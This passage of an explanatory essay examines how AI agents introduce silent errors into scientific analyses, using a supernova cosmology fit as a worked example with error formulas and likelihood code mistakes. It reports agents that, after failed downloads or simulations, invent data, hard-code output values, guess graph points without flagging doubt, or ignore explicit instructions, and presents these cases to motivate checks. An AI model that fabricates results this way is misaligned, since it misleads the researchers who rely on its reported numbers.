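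Some mistakes also have no effect until a later step. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which disturbed scientific agents partway through multi-step problems, found that the effect sometimes appeared only when the agent reused the affected information. In a supernova analysis, a misread column may not affect the download or the timing test, but then change a number in the fit.

### How far a mistake moves the fitted values

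Right and wrong are too coarse for a measurement, because a slip that shifts ΩΛ by 0.0001 does not matter and one that shifts it by 0.1 does. For small mistakes in the data, the shift follows from a formula that physicists use to estimate systematic errors:

δθ = F⁻¹ Jᵀ C⁻¹ δd, with F = Jᵀ C⁻¹ J

The symbols have these meanings in the supernova fit:

- **δd** is the list of mistakes in the data, one entry for each of the 580 distance moduli.
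- **δθ** is the resulting change in the fitted parameters, ΩΛ and H0.
- **J** is a table of sensitivities with 580 rows and two columns. Each entry is the change in one predicted distance modulus per unit change in one parameter.
- **C** is the covariance matrix of the data. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives precise measurements more weight than poor ones.
- **F** is the Fisher matrix, which measures how much the data say about the parameters. Its inverse is the covariance matrix of the fitted parameters, and the square roots of its diagonal are their error bars.

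The raised T means that rows and columns swap places.

The derivation takes three lines. The best fit minimises the chi-square, (d − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (d − μ), where μ now stands for the list of predictions. At the minimum, small changes in the parameters make no difference, so

Jᵀ C⁻¹ (d − μ) = 0

A mistake changes the data by δd, and the fit responds with new parameters that change the predictions by J δθ. The condition must still hold, so

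Jᵀ C⁻¹ (δd − J δθ) = 0

and solving for δθ gives the formula. It assumes flat priors whose limits the posterior does not reach, and a shift small enough that J stays about the same. It also covers mistakes in the model code: predictions that are too high by some amount have the same effect as data that are too low by that amount.

The formula has a useful companion. On average over the noise, a mistake raises the minimum chi-square by

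Δχ² = δdᵀ C⁻¹ δd − δθᵀ F δθ

The first term is the total size of the mistake, measured in units of the data errors. The term after the minus sign is the part that changes in the fitted parameters absorb. Only the remainder makes the fit worse. A mistake that affects the data in the same way as a change in the parameters therefore shifts the result the most and worsens the fit the least.

### A drift of 0.05 magnitudes

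Suppose a mistake adds 0.05 z to every distance modulus, so that a supernova at redshift 1 appears 0.05 magnitudes too faint and a nearby one is almost unaffected. An agent could cause this kind of error by applying the host-mass correction twice, if the mix of host galaxies changes with redshift. A calibration error shared by many distant supernovae can have a similar effect.

At low redshift, the effect on ΩΛ needs only pencil and paper. The deceleration parameter, q0, describes how quickly the expansion is slowing today, and it is negative if the expansion is speeding up. The square root in the distance formula is the expansion rate relative to today's, and for small z it is approximately

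1 + (3/2)(1 − ΩΛ) z = 1 + (1 + q0) z

which gives q0 = 1/2 − (3/2) ΩΛ for a flat universe. With ΩΛ = 0.7, q0 is −0.55. Integrating the inverse of this expression and multiplying by 1 + z gives the luminosity distance:

d_L ≈ (cz / H0) · [1 + (1 − q0) z / 2]

For small x, 5 log₁₀(1 + x) is about 2.17 x, so the distance modulus is

μ ≈ 5 log₁₀(cz / H0) + 1.086 (1 − q0) z + constant

Since 1 − q0 equals 1/2 + (3/2) ΩΛ, raising ΩΛ by a small amount δΩΛ raises μ by 1.086 × 1.5 × z × δΩΛ, or 1.63 z δΩΛ. The spurious drift has exactly the same shape, so the fit matches it by setting

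1.63 z · δΩΛ = 0.05 z

which gives δΩΛ = 0.031. With an uncertainty of 0.02, as in the statistical-only fit of Suzuki and colleagues, that is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Neither the number of supernovae nor their error bars enter the result, so more data would not reduce the shift. They would shrink the error bar around the wrong value.

At higher redshift, distances respond less strongly to ΩΛ than this approximation suggests. At redshift 1, the response is 1.29 instead of 1.63. For 580 supernovae spread evenly between redshifts 0 and 1, each with an error of 0.2 magnitudes, the full formula gives a shift of about 0.04. The drift no longer has quite the same shape as a change in ΩΛ. This should raise chi-square by only a few hundredths, whereas chance alone makes the chi-square of such a sample vary by about 34.

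A typing error in one row has a very different effect. If one supernova at redshift 1 is recorded as one magnitude too faint, the expected chi-square rises by almost 25 and the point sits five error bars from the curve, so anyone who looks at the residuals will notice it. Yet ΩΛ moves by only 0.007, about a third of its uncertainty. An agent that checks for outliers will find this harmless error but miss the drift.

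The linear formula is not enough for large mistakes, such as the wrong exponent mentioned earlier, (1 + z′)² in place of (1 + z′)³. With sensitivities from the correct model, the formula predicts that ΩΛ drops from 0.7 to about 0.6 at low redshift. Matching the faulty curve to the correct one directly gives 0.55, and a fit over the whole redshift range gives about 0.5. The formula predicts the right direction but underestimates the size of the drop by a factor of two, which is still accurate enough to show that the mistake matters.

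### Four kinds of mistake

Most classifications of agent failures start from the cause. For instance, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorts failures by who or what was responsible, the stage of the work and the ability involved, using 1,196 cases from the software platform GitHub along with cases from the literature. This helps engineers repair the system. But people report the failures they notice, and anyone judging a finished measurement needs to know how a mistake changed the number. Mistakes fall into four classes according to their effect on that number.

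| Class | Effect on the reported parameter | Supernova example | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | None | Constant offset in all distances, when only ΩΛ is reported and the offset is free | Unchanged |
| Shifting | Wrong value | Drift of 0.05 magnitudes per unit redshift | Nearly unchanged if the mistake imitates a parameter; worse otherwise |
| Narrowing | Error bar too small | Every supernova entered twice | Reduced chi-square unchanged if rows are duplicated or shared errors left out; worse if single errors are too small |
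| Fatal | No usable result | Redshift and distance columns swapped | Absurd, or no fit at all |

The class of a mistake depends on what the agent reports and which model it fits. The constant offset in the table would count as shifting if the agent reported H0. If the agent fixed H0 at 70, the fit would absorb part of the offset into ΩΛ.

Mistakes that make the error bar too small deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because the central value can still be right. Suppose an agent merges two tables and every supernova appears twice. The best-fit ΩΛ does not change. Chi-square doubles, but so does the number of data points, so the reduced chi-square stays near one. The error bar shrinks by a factor of √2, from 0.020 to 0.014, although the agent has no new information. Leaving out shared errors also narrows the error bar, and it can shift the result because it changes how much weight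 each supernova gets. This is one reason Suzuki and colleagues' matter share moved when they included systematic errors. An error bar that is too wide wastes information but rarely leads to a false claim.

Fatal mistakes waste time, but they are the easiest to catch, and an agent that reads its own error messages will repair many of them. Mistakes that narrow the uncertainty, or that shift the result by mimicking a change in a parameter, are more dangerous. A good chi-square is almost no evidence that either kind is absent, so the analyst has to check for them at the steps where they enter, starting with the data file.

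## Downloading, reading and selecting the data

Before an agent can fit a model, it has to find the right release of the data, download it, parse it, interpret the columns, handle missing values, select rows and often join several tables. Each step may take only a line or two of code, and most mistakes in that code still produce a table that the fitting program accepts.

### Finding the right file and getting all of it

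Archives often keep old releases online. The Supernova Cosmology Project still has a page for Union2, the predecessor of Union2.1, with its own distance table and covariance matrices. An agent that follows the wrong link gets 557 supernovae instead of 580 and can still complete the fit. It can catch the mistake by counting the rows if it knows how many to expect.

A search by topic can return the wrong data. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for climate and environmental data. One system returned a Greenland ice core when asked for an Antarctic one, and ocean profiles from 2006 when asked for profiles from 2019. The files held the right kind of measurement, so the errors could be detected only from the coordinates and dates.

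Files can also change within a release. Betoule's *SDSS-II/SNLS3 Joint Light-curve Analysis* (2015), the web page for another supernova collection, JLA, lists six versions. The fifth replaced a covariance file that had wrong entries. The error did not affect cosmological fits, but an analyst who records only "JLA" cannot tell later which file the agent used. For some files, the page also gives a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does.

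A server that cannot deliver a file often sends a web page with an error message instead. If the agent's script ignores the server's status code, it saves that page under the name of the data file. A strict parser will then fail, but one that skips malformed lines may return an empty or very short table. The agent can spot this by checking the file's size and first few lines.

Truncated files are harder to notice than unreadable ones. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs. When the agents had no permission to read a file, they mostly reported the problem, and 15 per cent of those runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The share was 38 per cent when a tool returned only part of the data and no error message. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue "across all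 rows" as 32,000 dollars. The correct total was 48,750 dollars.

Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but this agent correctly added up the rows it had and made up no values. That may be why an instruction never to make up values did not help with partial data, where the rate of wrong answers was 38 per cent without the instruction and 40 per cent with it. Supervision by a stronger model lowered the rate only to 32 per cent, because the supervisor usually stepped in only after an error message. The four agents ran on small or older models, and today's best models may be more likely to check whether a short table is complete. Still, a cleanly truncated file may contain no sign of the missing rows, so the expected number of rows has to come from another source.

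Saved copies can be incomplete too. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe one system that stored its downloads by variable, years and region but not by month, so it later answered a request for the whole year with a June–August file. Another saved a shortened series under the full date range, which made the gap permanent. Comparing each file's first and last dates and number of time steps with the request would have caught both errors.

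### When the download fails

An agent that cannot get the data should stop and report the failure, but some agents make up data and carry on. In two of the climate systems, agents responded to a failed download by filling variables with random numbers and giving them names that suggested model output. In another incident, an agent tried every route to a cloud archive, ended at a page that required payment, and then invented the fields it could not download. A person noticed the invented data only when reading the final answer.

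Agents sometimes invent data when they cannot read a source or get their own code to work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to combine the results of several feeding trials. One source had its numbers in images that the agent's reading tool could not interpret, and the tool reported that it could not estimate them. The agent then wrote its own guesses at the average weight gains into the code and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals and p-values. Some of its other inputs were genuine, and it labeled the step a "reconstruction", but its main conclusion depended on the invented numbers.

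*PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, found that in several tasks agents filled the output files with hard-coded values or fitted curves when their simulations failed or ran too slowly. The files had the required format, so they looked like real results.

Language models can also make mistakes when copying a table. In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026), a report on a graduate class, one student gave models a paper and asked for one of its tables in machine-readable form. The models sometimes returned completely different numbers.

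Made-up supernova data would pass almost every later check. Suppose the download fails and the agent simulates 580 supernovae with ΩΛ = 0.7 and a scatter of 0.2 magnitudes. The chains converge, the reduced chi-square is near one, and ΩΛ comes out close to the published value because the agent simulated the data with a similar value. Comparison with a reference result exposes many other mistakes, but here it would make the analysis look correct. The same is true if the agent reconstructs the table from memory.

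The download step should therefore either produce a verified file or stop. Kuznetsov and colleagues now forbid synthetic replacements. A program also scans the agent's code for random numbers presented as model output and blocks the run if it finds any, which has already happened. Analysts still need simulated data for parameter recovery tests, so a supernova pipeline should keep these data in separate, clearly named files that the main fit cannot read.

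### What the columns mean

Some parsing mistakes lose only one row, which usually does less damage than misreading a whole column. For example, if a file of 580 supernovae has no line of column names, pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, reads the first supernova as the column names unless the agent specifies otherwise, leaving 579 rows.

One of the climate systems passed latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order for more than two years, so its species lists came from the wrong part of the planet. When a deep-sea fish turned up in an answer about an inland garden, the language model wrote that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". Asking an agent whether its data look plausible is therefore a weak check. Testing a few rows whose correct values are known is safer.

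Data files can declare the wrong units. In one climate model's rainfall files, the declared unit did not match the numbers, and the group recorded its interpretation only in a comment in its own code. A range check would catch a large conversion error but not a small one.

The redshift column in a supernova table is a good example of a small one. Astronomers usually publish a heliocentric redshift, z_hel, which is the redshift as seen from the Sun. But the Sun moves at about 370 km/s relative to the cosmic microwave background, and this changes the redshift slightly. In the part of *The Pantheon+ Analysis* that deals with redshifts, Carr and colleagues give the correction:

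1 + z_hel = (1 + z_cmb)(1 + z_Sun), with z_Sun ≈ −(v/c) cos α

Here v is the Sun's speed, and α is the angle between the supernova and the direction of the Sun's motion. The integral in the distance formula should use the corrected redshift, z_cmb, with a further correction for the motion of the supernova's own galaxy.

Suppose the agent uses z_hel instead. For a supernova straight ahead of the Sun, the redshift is too small by v/c, or about 0.0012. At low redshift, μ is 5 log₁₀ z plus a constant, so at z = 0.02 the predicted distance modulus is too small by

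δμ ≈ (5 / ln 10) · δz / z = 2.17 × 0.00123 / 0.02 = 0.13

The supernova then seems 0.13 magnitudes too faint for its redshift. One in the direction opposite to the Sun's motion seems too bright by about the same amount, and one at right angles to the motion is unaffected. The error shrinks to about 0.05 magnitudes at z = 0.05 and to less than 0.01 at z = 0.5. *New Constraints on Anisotropic Expansion from Supernovae Type Ia* (2021) applies the same formula to the motions of the host galaxies, where a speed of 200 km/s at z = 0.01 gives an error of 0.14 magnitudes.

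This mistake hardly shows in the fit. For supernovae spread evenly over the sky, the errors cancel on average and add a scatter of about 0.08 magnitudes at z = 0.02, which raises the total from the natural 0.2 to 0.21. But surveys do not cover the sky evenly, so the errors may not cancel. If the nearby supernovae seemed 0.02 magnitudes too faint on average, and the distant ones were near z = 0.5, the fitted ΩΛ would fall by about 0.03, more than its statistical uncertainty.

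The agent can test for the mistake by plotting the residuals, the differences between data and curve, against cos α. The residuals show no trend if the redshifts are right, but heliocentric redshifts produce a slope of 0.13 at z = 0.02. With 100 supernovae, the agent could measure that slope to about ±0.035 and so detect it at almost four standard deviations. The test needs sky positions, which the Union2.1 distance table does not include. The table also has only one redshift column, so the agent has to check the documentation to find out which redshift it contains.

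Specialists have made this mistake too. Carr and colleagues reviewed 2,607 published redshifts and found that every supernova from the Hubble Space Telescope had its heliocentric redshift in the column for corrected ones. Those supernovae are so distant that the error made little difference. All the corrections together, including 990 updated heliocentric redshifts, changed H0 by 0.12, while its uncertainty is 1.0.

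An error with the same sign for every supernova does more harm. *A blinded determination of H0 from low-redshift Type Ia supernovae* (2017) cites an estimate that a shift of 0.00026 in all redshifts, about a fifth of the largest shift caused by the Sun's motion, can bias H0 by 0.3 per cent. The exact form of the correction also matters a little. Pantheon, an older catalogue, used an approximation that is accurate only at low redshift. *Effects of Supernova Redshift Uncertainties on the Determination of Cosmological Parameters* (2020) found that correcting the approximation raised H0 by 0.17 and lowered the matter share by 0.007.

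### Missing values and selected rows

Many archives mark a missing value with an impossible number, such as −99 or 10²⁰. Zero is a worse choice because it can be a real value. Two of the Hubble samples that Carr and colleagues checked had zeros for the sky coordinates, so earlier analysts had calculated the Sun's effect for the wrong part of the sky.

Some missing-value codes go unnoticed because the calculation turns them into valid numbers. If a file records a missing distance-modulus error as −9, for example, the likelihood uses a variance of 81, and the supernova has almost no effect on the fit. The minimum and maximum of each column reveal most such codes, and a count of repeated values helps to find zeros that stand for missing data.

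Selecting rows by a cutoff requires deciding whether to include values exactly equal to it. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes an agent that got this wrong. Researchers in London tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five stages of clinical data analysis: proposing research questions, planning the statistics, preparing the data and selecting patients, running the analysis, and writing up the results. They used a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, and compared the output with a published analysis.

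The study had 27 runs. In nine, Claude only proposed questions. In another nine, it received the aims of the published analysis, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, the researchers gave it a plan. Each group had three runs in each of three modes: ordinary chat, a coding tool, and Cowork, the most autonomous.

Claude chose the right statistical framework in all nine of its own plans. But for the first outcome, the time until an eye reached good vision, seven of the nine runs selected 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The researchers traced the loss of 184 eyes in six of the runs to a strict inequality ("less than" or "greater than"), which excludes the boundary value. Because most runs made the same choice, a majority vote would have produced the wrong number.

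The mistake showed only in the row count, not in the main results. The median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. The published hazard ratio was 1.434, meaning that eyes that could read five more letters on a chart at the start reached good vision at a 43 per cent higher rate. One run with 184 missing eyes gave 1.427, the same as a run with the full number. Five other runs reported 1.075 per letter, equivalent to 1.44 for five letters. The missing eyes happened not to affect this estimate.

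A plan with explicit selection rules mostly solved the problem. Seven of the eight completed runs that used the researchers' plan selected 5,978 eyes. (According to the article's text, all eight did, but its results table lists 5,809 for one.) In many of these runs, Claude wrongly included the number of injections in the regression, despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out and an explanation of why, and in four runs the hazard ratio came out between 1.22 and 1.26.

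The write-ups mostly copied the computed numbers correctly, so any errors in those numbers carried over. Eight of the 17 were fully satisfactory and two had serious errors. The study covers one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned, so it provides little evidence about how agents handle messy files.

A filter can also keep different rows after an earlier step changes the data. When Carr and colleagues corrected the redshifts, the number of supernovae in the range they used to fit H0 (z = 0.0233 to 0.15) rose from 504 to 512. An agent should therefore recount the rows whenever it changes a column that a filter uses.

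### Joining tables and keeping the covariance matrix

To plot residuals against direction, an agent must combine the distances with a table of sky positions. If it matches the tables by name, repeated names can multiply rows and different spellings can drop them. Pantheon+ contains 1,701 light curves of 1,550 supernovae, so repeats are common. Names also differ between catalogues. Carr and colleagues found one supernova listed as "vespesian" instead of "vespasian", with the coordinates of another supernova, Obama. They recommend a dictionary of all the names for each object.

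If the distance table should keep its 580 rows, the agent can require exactly 580 rows after the join and list every name without a match. It should also check that each supernova appears once, because one duplicate and one missing row would leave the total unchanged.

The covariance matrix needs particular care because its rows and columns often have no labels. Only their position links them to the supernovae, so row 17 of the matrix belongs to row 17 of the original table. If the agent sorts the table by redshift, the matrix still has the right size, but its entries belong to the wrong supernovae. The agent can prevent this by numbering the rows of the table before sorting or filtering it.

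The Supernova Cosmology Project offers two covariance matrices for Union2.1, one with systematic errors and one without. A fit will run without either, so the list of files to download has to name the right one. The agent may still not use it. In one of the climate incidents, an agent found the file with the correct area of each grid cell but weighted the cells by a rough formula instead.

### Is poor documentation the main cause?

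Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that preparing data for agents deserves as much attention as improving the agents. Scientists usually publish data for other experts, who know the field's conventions and can ask a colleague when something is unclear. An agent often cannot do either. In a survey of 4,041 papers describing datasets, only 8 per cent discussed how far the data could be generalised. A better model will read the documentation more carefully, but this does not help when the documentation omits the information it needs.

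One proposal is for each dataset to come with machine-readable information on its exact version, units and known faults, a tested loading program, and a statement of what it may validly be compared with. Such data are called AWARE, short for actionable, well-described, auditable, recipe-equipped and epistemically labelled.

An agent cannot tell from the number 0.0187 alone whether a redshift is heliocentric. The JLA page defines both redshift columns and notes that the luminosity distance needs both. It also states that the magnitudes already include a bias correction, which should keep an agent from applying it twice.

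Kuznetsov and colleagues open with a case that fits their argument less well. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) gave six language models seven hydrology tasks. When the models wrote their own code, 9 of 168 runs were correct (5 per cent). When they could only combine tools that experts had already tested, 137 of 168 were correct (82 per cent). But the models had the same information about the data in both conditions. In one run, GPT-5 found the variable for the area of each grid cell but did not account for cells that are partly ocean, yet the figure looked fine and the basin averages were within 1 to 2 per cent of the reference.

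The large gain therefore came from tested tools, as Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also favours the tools, because a run counted as correct only if its numbers matched the reference bit for bit, and the reference came from a workflow built by hand with the same tools. Some code that differed from the reference may have been scientifically acceptable. Even so, two thirds of the runs with free code crashed, and the models' attempts to repair those crashes produced 6 correct results and 39 silent failures.

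Better documentation did solve one problem in the same project. In an early version of Zhou, Qian and Leung's list of tools, an entry for evaporation data did not name the variable inside the file, and every model they tried used the wrong name. Once they listed a single dataset and named its variable, every model used the correct one.

Agents need documentation for facts they cannot work out from the numbers, such as the type of redshift or the exact selection rule, but the evidence does not show that documentation matters more than reasoning. Agents also ignore what they have read, as Claude did with the instruction about injections. More documentation may not prevent this, but a program that checks the result can catch it. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest a direct test that gives the same agent, with the same model and tools, ordinary data and AWARE data and compares the number of silent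 errors.

### Checks before the fit

An agent should run these checks and save the output before it fits anything:

- Source and version: record the web address, release, download date and name of every file, including the covariance matrix.
- Checksum: compare it with the publisher's. If there is none, store one at the first download. It can show that later runs used the same file, though not that the first download was complete.
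- Row counts: print the number of rows before and after each filter and join, and explain every change. For Union2.1, the quality cuts should reduce 833 supernovae to 580.
- Value ranges: print the minimum, maximum and number of missing values for each column. In Union2.1, redshifts should lie between 0 and 2 and distance moduli between about 33 and 46, and every error should be positive.
- One published figure: reproduce it from the downloaded file. With JLA's own code, the published best-fit model should give −2 ln L = 682.9. For the Union2.1 distance table, the chi-square of the published best-fit curve should be roughly 580. The script has to compute the number, because a model may know it already: without any files, Claude could recall the 5,978 eyes that most runs with its own plans failed to select.

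## Writing the model and the likelihood in code

Once the table is clean, the agent can write the core of the analysis, a program that takes values of H0 and ΩΛ and returns the log-likelihood. The program may need only thirty lines, and current models can readily state the distance formula, but agents are worse at coding formulas than at explaining them. In *PRBench*, the best agent scored 78 per cent for understanding the method of a physics paper, 43 per cent for the code it wrote and 21 per cent for the accuracy of its numbers. Typical mistakes were wrong signs, wrong normalisation factors and omitted transformations, which often raised no error. In one task, an agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which shifted its laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds and reduced the intensity in the output window to almost zero.

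An agent can also mix two conventions that are each correct. One task concerned lattice QCD, which simulates the force between quarks on a grid. The paper described the quarks by their mass, but the agent switched to a modern formulation with a parameter written κ. It then mistook the paper's k, which stands for an unrelated quantity, for κ.

### What the program has to contain

The physical formula needs consistent units. With c in km/s and H0 in km/s per megaparsec, the luminosity distance is in megaparsecs, and μ = 5 log₁₀(d_L) + 25. An agent that enters c in metres per second makes every predicted μ 15 magnitudes too large. If H0 is limited to between 50 and 90, no fit is possible, but if the model has a free offset with wide limits, the offset settles at −15 and ΩΛ is still correct.

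The noise model describes how the data scatter around the prediction. For Gaussian errors, the full log-likelihood, as in *Toward Bayesian photometric cosmic chronometers* (2026), is

ln L = −½ [rᵀ C⁻¹ r + ln det C + n ln 2π]

Here r is the list of residuals, n is the number of residuals and C is the covariance matrix, with the variances of the data points on its diagonal. When C is fixed, the last two terms are constant and the program can leave them out.

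The Gaussian form of the likelihood is also a choice. Some analysts estimate C from a limited number of simulations, which makes the matrix uncertain. *KiDS-Legacy* (2026), a study of how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies, notes that the standard Gaussian form is then biased, and uses a form that allows for the uncertainty in C. *KiDS-1000* (2026), a related study, compared a Gaussian with a wider-tailed distribution and found nearly identical results. An agent can run the same comparison with little computation.

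Most models also contain nuisance parameters, which the scientist needs for the prediction but does not want to measure. *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* (2026) lists biases in measured galaxy shapes and errors in estimated redshifts as examples. The common magnitude offset in the supernova fit is also a nuisance parameter. Fixing a nuisance parameter at a best guess leaves its uncertainty out of the final error bar.

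Each free parameter needs a prior. For a flat prior, the program should return a log-prior of 0 inside the allowed range and −∞ outside it. An agent that returns 0 outside the range, meaning zero probability, removes the limits because values inside and outside then have the same log-prior. *CosmoFit* (2026), which describes a program for fitting cosmological models, warns that too narrow a range can cut off part of the posterior.

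### Five mistakes and their corrections

In the Python code below, `r` holds the residuals, `sigma` the errors and `model` the predictions. In the third row, `v` is `sigma**2 + scatter**2`, where `scatter` is an extra scatter that the program fits. In the fourth, `s` is the size of an error that all `n` supernovae share.

| Mistake | Wrong | Right | Effect on the supernova fit |
|---|---|---|---|
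| Natural logarithm for base 10 | `5*np.log(dL) + 25` | `5*np.log10(dL) + 25` | μ at z = 0.5 is 64.7 instead of 42.3 |
| Standard deviation used as variance | `r**2 / sigma` | `r**2 / sigma**2` | Error bars 2.2 times too wide |
| No normalisation for a fitted scatter | `-0.5*np.sum(r**2/v)` | `-0.5*np.sum(r**2/v + np.log(v))` | Scatter rises to its prior limit |
| Shared error treated as separate errors | `np.diag(sigma**2 + s**2)` | `np.diag(sigma**2) + s**2*np.ones((n, n))` | Error bars too narrow |
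| Selection ignored | `norm.logpdf(m, model, sigma)` | `norm.logpdf(m, model, sigma) - norm.logcdf((m_lim - model)/sigma)` | ΩΛ too low |

The logarithm mistake is obvious in the distance formula but much harder to see in the noise model. Nearby supernovae need an extra error term for the motions of their host galaxies, equal to (5/ln 10) · σ_v/(cz). For a typical speed σ_v of 300 km/s at z = 0.02, this is 0.11 magnitudes. An agent that forgets the ln 10 gets 0.25, which halves the weight of these supernovae in the fit.

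Using a standard deviation as a variance gives a reduced chi-square of about 0.2 when the errors are 0.2 magnitudes, so the agent can notice the mistake if it prints that number. A test with every error set to 1 would not detect it, because the standard deviation and variance would be equal.

The third mistake happens when an agent reuses the formula for fixed errors in a model that also fits the scatter. Suppose all N supernovae have the same total variance v, and S is the sum of their squared residuals. Then, apart from a constant,

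ln L = −½ (S/v + N ln v)

The first term favours a large v and the second a small one, so the likelihood peaks at v = S/N, the scatter in the data. Without the second term, a larger scatter always raises the likelihood, so the fitted scatter moves to the upper limit of its prior. With a limit of 1 magnitude, the error bar on ΩΛ becomes about five times too wide. For Union2.1, a fitted extra scatter should come out near zero, because Suzuki and colleagues had already widened the errors to account for it.

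Selection effects arise because a telescope misses faint objects. Near the limit of a survey, it detects mainly the supernovae that are brighter than average, and they look closer than they are. If the limit is 0.2 magnitudes fainter than the average supernova at some redshift, and the scatter is also 0.2 magnitudes, the detected supernovae are on average 0.06 magnitudes brighter than the full population. If this affected a whole sample at z = 0.5 but none of the nearby supernovae, the fitted ΩΛ would drop by about 0.08.

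Ignoring selection also tends to make the fit look better, because the missing faint supernovae reduce the scatter of the rest from 0.2 to 0.16 magnitudes, which lowers chi-square. The correction in the table divides the probability of each magnitude `m` by the probability that the telescope would have detected the supernova, assuming a sharp limit `m_lim`. The agent should leave this correction out if the publishers have already adjusted the magnitudes, as they did for JLA.

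### A calibration error that all the supernovae share

The fourth mistake deserves a worked example. Take 580 supernovae, each with an independent scatter of σ = 0.2 magnitudes, and suppose the zero point of the camera is uncertain by s = 0.02 magnitudes. The variance of the average magnitude is

σ²/N + s²

The independent errors contribute 0.2/√580 = 0.0083 magnitudes. Adding the shared calibration error gives a total of √(0.0083² + 0.02²) = 0.0217 magnitudes. An agent that leaves out the calibration error reports an uncertainty 2.6 times too small.

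Chi-square does not reveal the omission, because the fitted offset absorbs any shift that all 580 points share. More data make the problem worse. With 5,800 supernovae, the agent would report an error of 0.0026 magnitudes when the true error is 0.0202, almost eight times larger.

The covariance matrix for this case has σ² + s² on the diagonal and s² everywhere else. An agent that knows about the calibration error may still add s² only to the diagonal, which is the wrong form shown in the table. This treats the zero point as varying independently between supernovae and raises the error of the average by only 0.5 per cent.

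Which result is affected depends on which errors the supernovae share. An error common to all of them doesn't affect ΩΛ, but it does affect H0 if independent distances to some host galaxies make H0 measurable. In this example, the agent would report an error bar on H0 of 0.3 km/s per megaparsec, when it should be 0.7.

An error that only some of the supernovae share does affect ΩΛ. Suppose half are very nearby and the other half, observed with a different telescope, are at z = 0.5. If only the distant half has the 0.02 calibration error, the uncertainty on ΩΛ should be 0.034 instead of 0.022. The fit has one free parameter for each group's average, so chi-square again stays the same.

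The agent can also code a shared error by adding a nuisance parameter Δ to the predictions for the affected supernovae and giving it a Gaussian prior with a width of 0.02. After averaging over Δ, the posterior for ΩΛ exactly matches the one from the covariance matrix. Running both versions separately is a good test of the code, but including both in one fit counts the error twice.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Rawat and Flek mentioned a covariance matrix in their requests, so an agent that follows those requests literally will assume independent errors.

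### A missing term in a fusion simulation

A likelihood can have the right noise model but the wrong physics. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in TMAP8, an open-source program that simulates how tritium moves through materials. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen and a fuel for fusion.

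The team at Idaho National Laboratory used coding agents to add two validation cases to TMAP8, which compare the program's output with published experiments. The experiments came from other institutions, and each case had to include something new to TMAP8. For the first, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had to implement a published model of tritium escaping from a heated ceramic. For the second, Codex with GPT-5.4 had to develop a model of deuterium escaping from oxidised tungsten, because none existed. Both agents were given a file of project rules, and before writing code they had to read the experimental paper, answer questions about it and propose a plan.

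In the ceramic, radiation damage creates defects that trap tritium. Heating frees some of the trapped atoms and also repairs the defects, which releases the atoms inside them. The trapped concentration C_T therefore follows

dC_T/dt = (newly trapped atoms) − a·C_T − k·C_T

where a is the rate at which atoms escape from intact traps and k is the rate at which heat removes the traps. The agent left out the last term. The source paper was ambiguous on this point, and the agent copied its omission. As a result, the simulation kept too much tritium trapped and responded wrongly to the repair of defects. Human review and testing found the mistake, which automated checks alone had not.

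The published parameters gave a typical error of 23.1 per cent against the measured release curve. Tuning eight parameters reduced it to 9.2 per cent. The tuned values suggest that a good fit would not have revealed that the term was missing. At 700 K, they give a rate *k* of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per second, some 60,000 times smaller than *a*. Removing the term from the tuned model would hardly change the curve for this sample, but could matter in a material whose defects heal faster.

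A tester could find the omission without any data by checking a limiting case. If the tester switches off trapping and ordinary escape and lets heat remove all the traps, no tritium can remain trapped, but the program without the last term would still count some as trapped.

Bhave and colleagues conclude that independent human review is essential because people can reason beyond the source document. Their example supports having someone question the source, although a simple test could have done some of that checking. With two cases and no comparison group, they cannot estimate how often agents copy such omissions. They report another silent error in the tungsten case, where the agent made up some of the points it was supposed to read from a graph and expressed no doubt about them. The team then read the graph by hand.

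### Repeated attempts at quantum solvers

Agents usually get several attempts at their code. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeated attempts help. The study tested five language models on writing quantum solvers, programs that use quantum computing methods to find, for example, the lowest energy of a molecule. The test covered five kinds of problem with four versions each, and each model had ten runs per version with up to ten attempts per run.

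After every attempt, a script ran the code and compared its answer with a trusted conventional solver's. If the answers differed or the code crashed, the model received its own output and tried again. In one of two setups, it also received the correct answer. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded, averaged over the models and both setups.

| Problem | First attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
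|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of magnetic spins | 29.5% | 78.5% | 88% |
| Dividing a network (MaxCut) | 25.3% | 80.3% | 90.5% |
| Hydrogen molecule | 12.8% | 26.3% | 29% |
| Particles and fields in one dimension | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9% |
| Strongly interacting electrons | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Retries helped most on the two easier problems, and most of the gain came within five attempts. Baresi and colleagues conclude that feedback mainly helps fix syntax and software library problems, and helps less with mistakes in the algorithm or the numbers. This makes sense, because an error message often points to a line of code, while a wrong energy value doesn't show where the mistake is.

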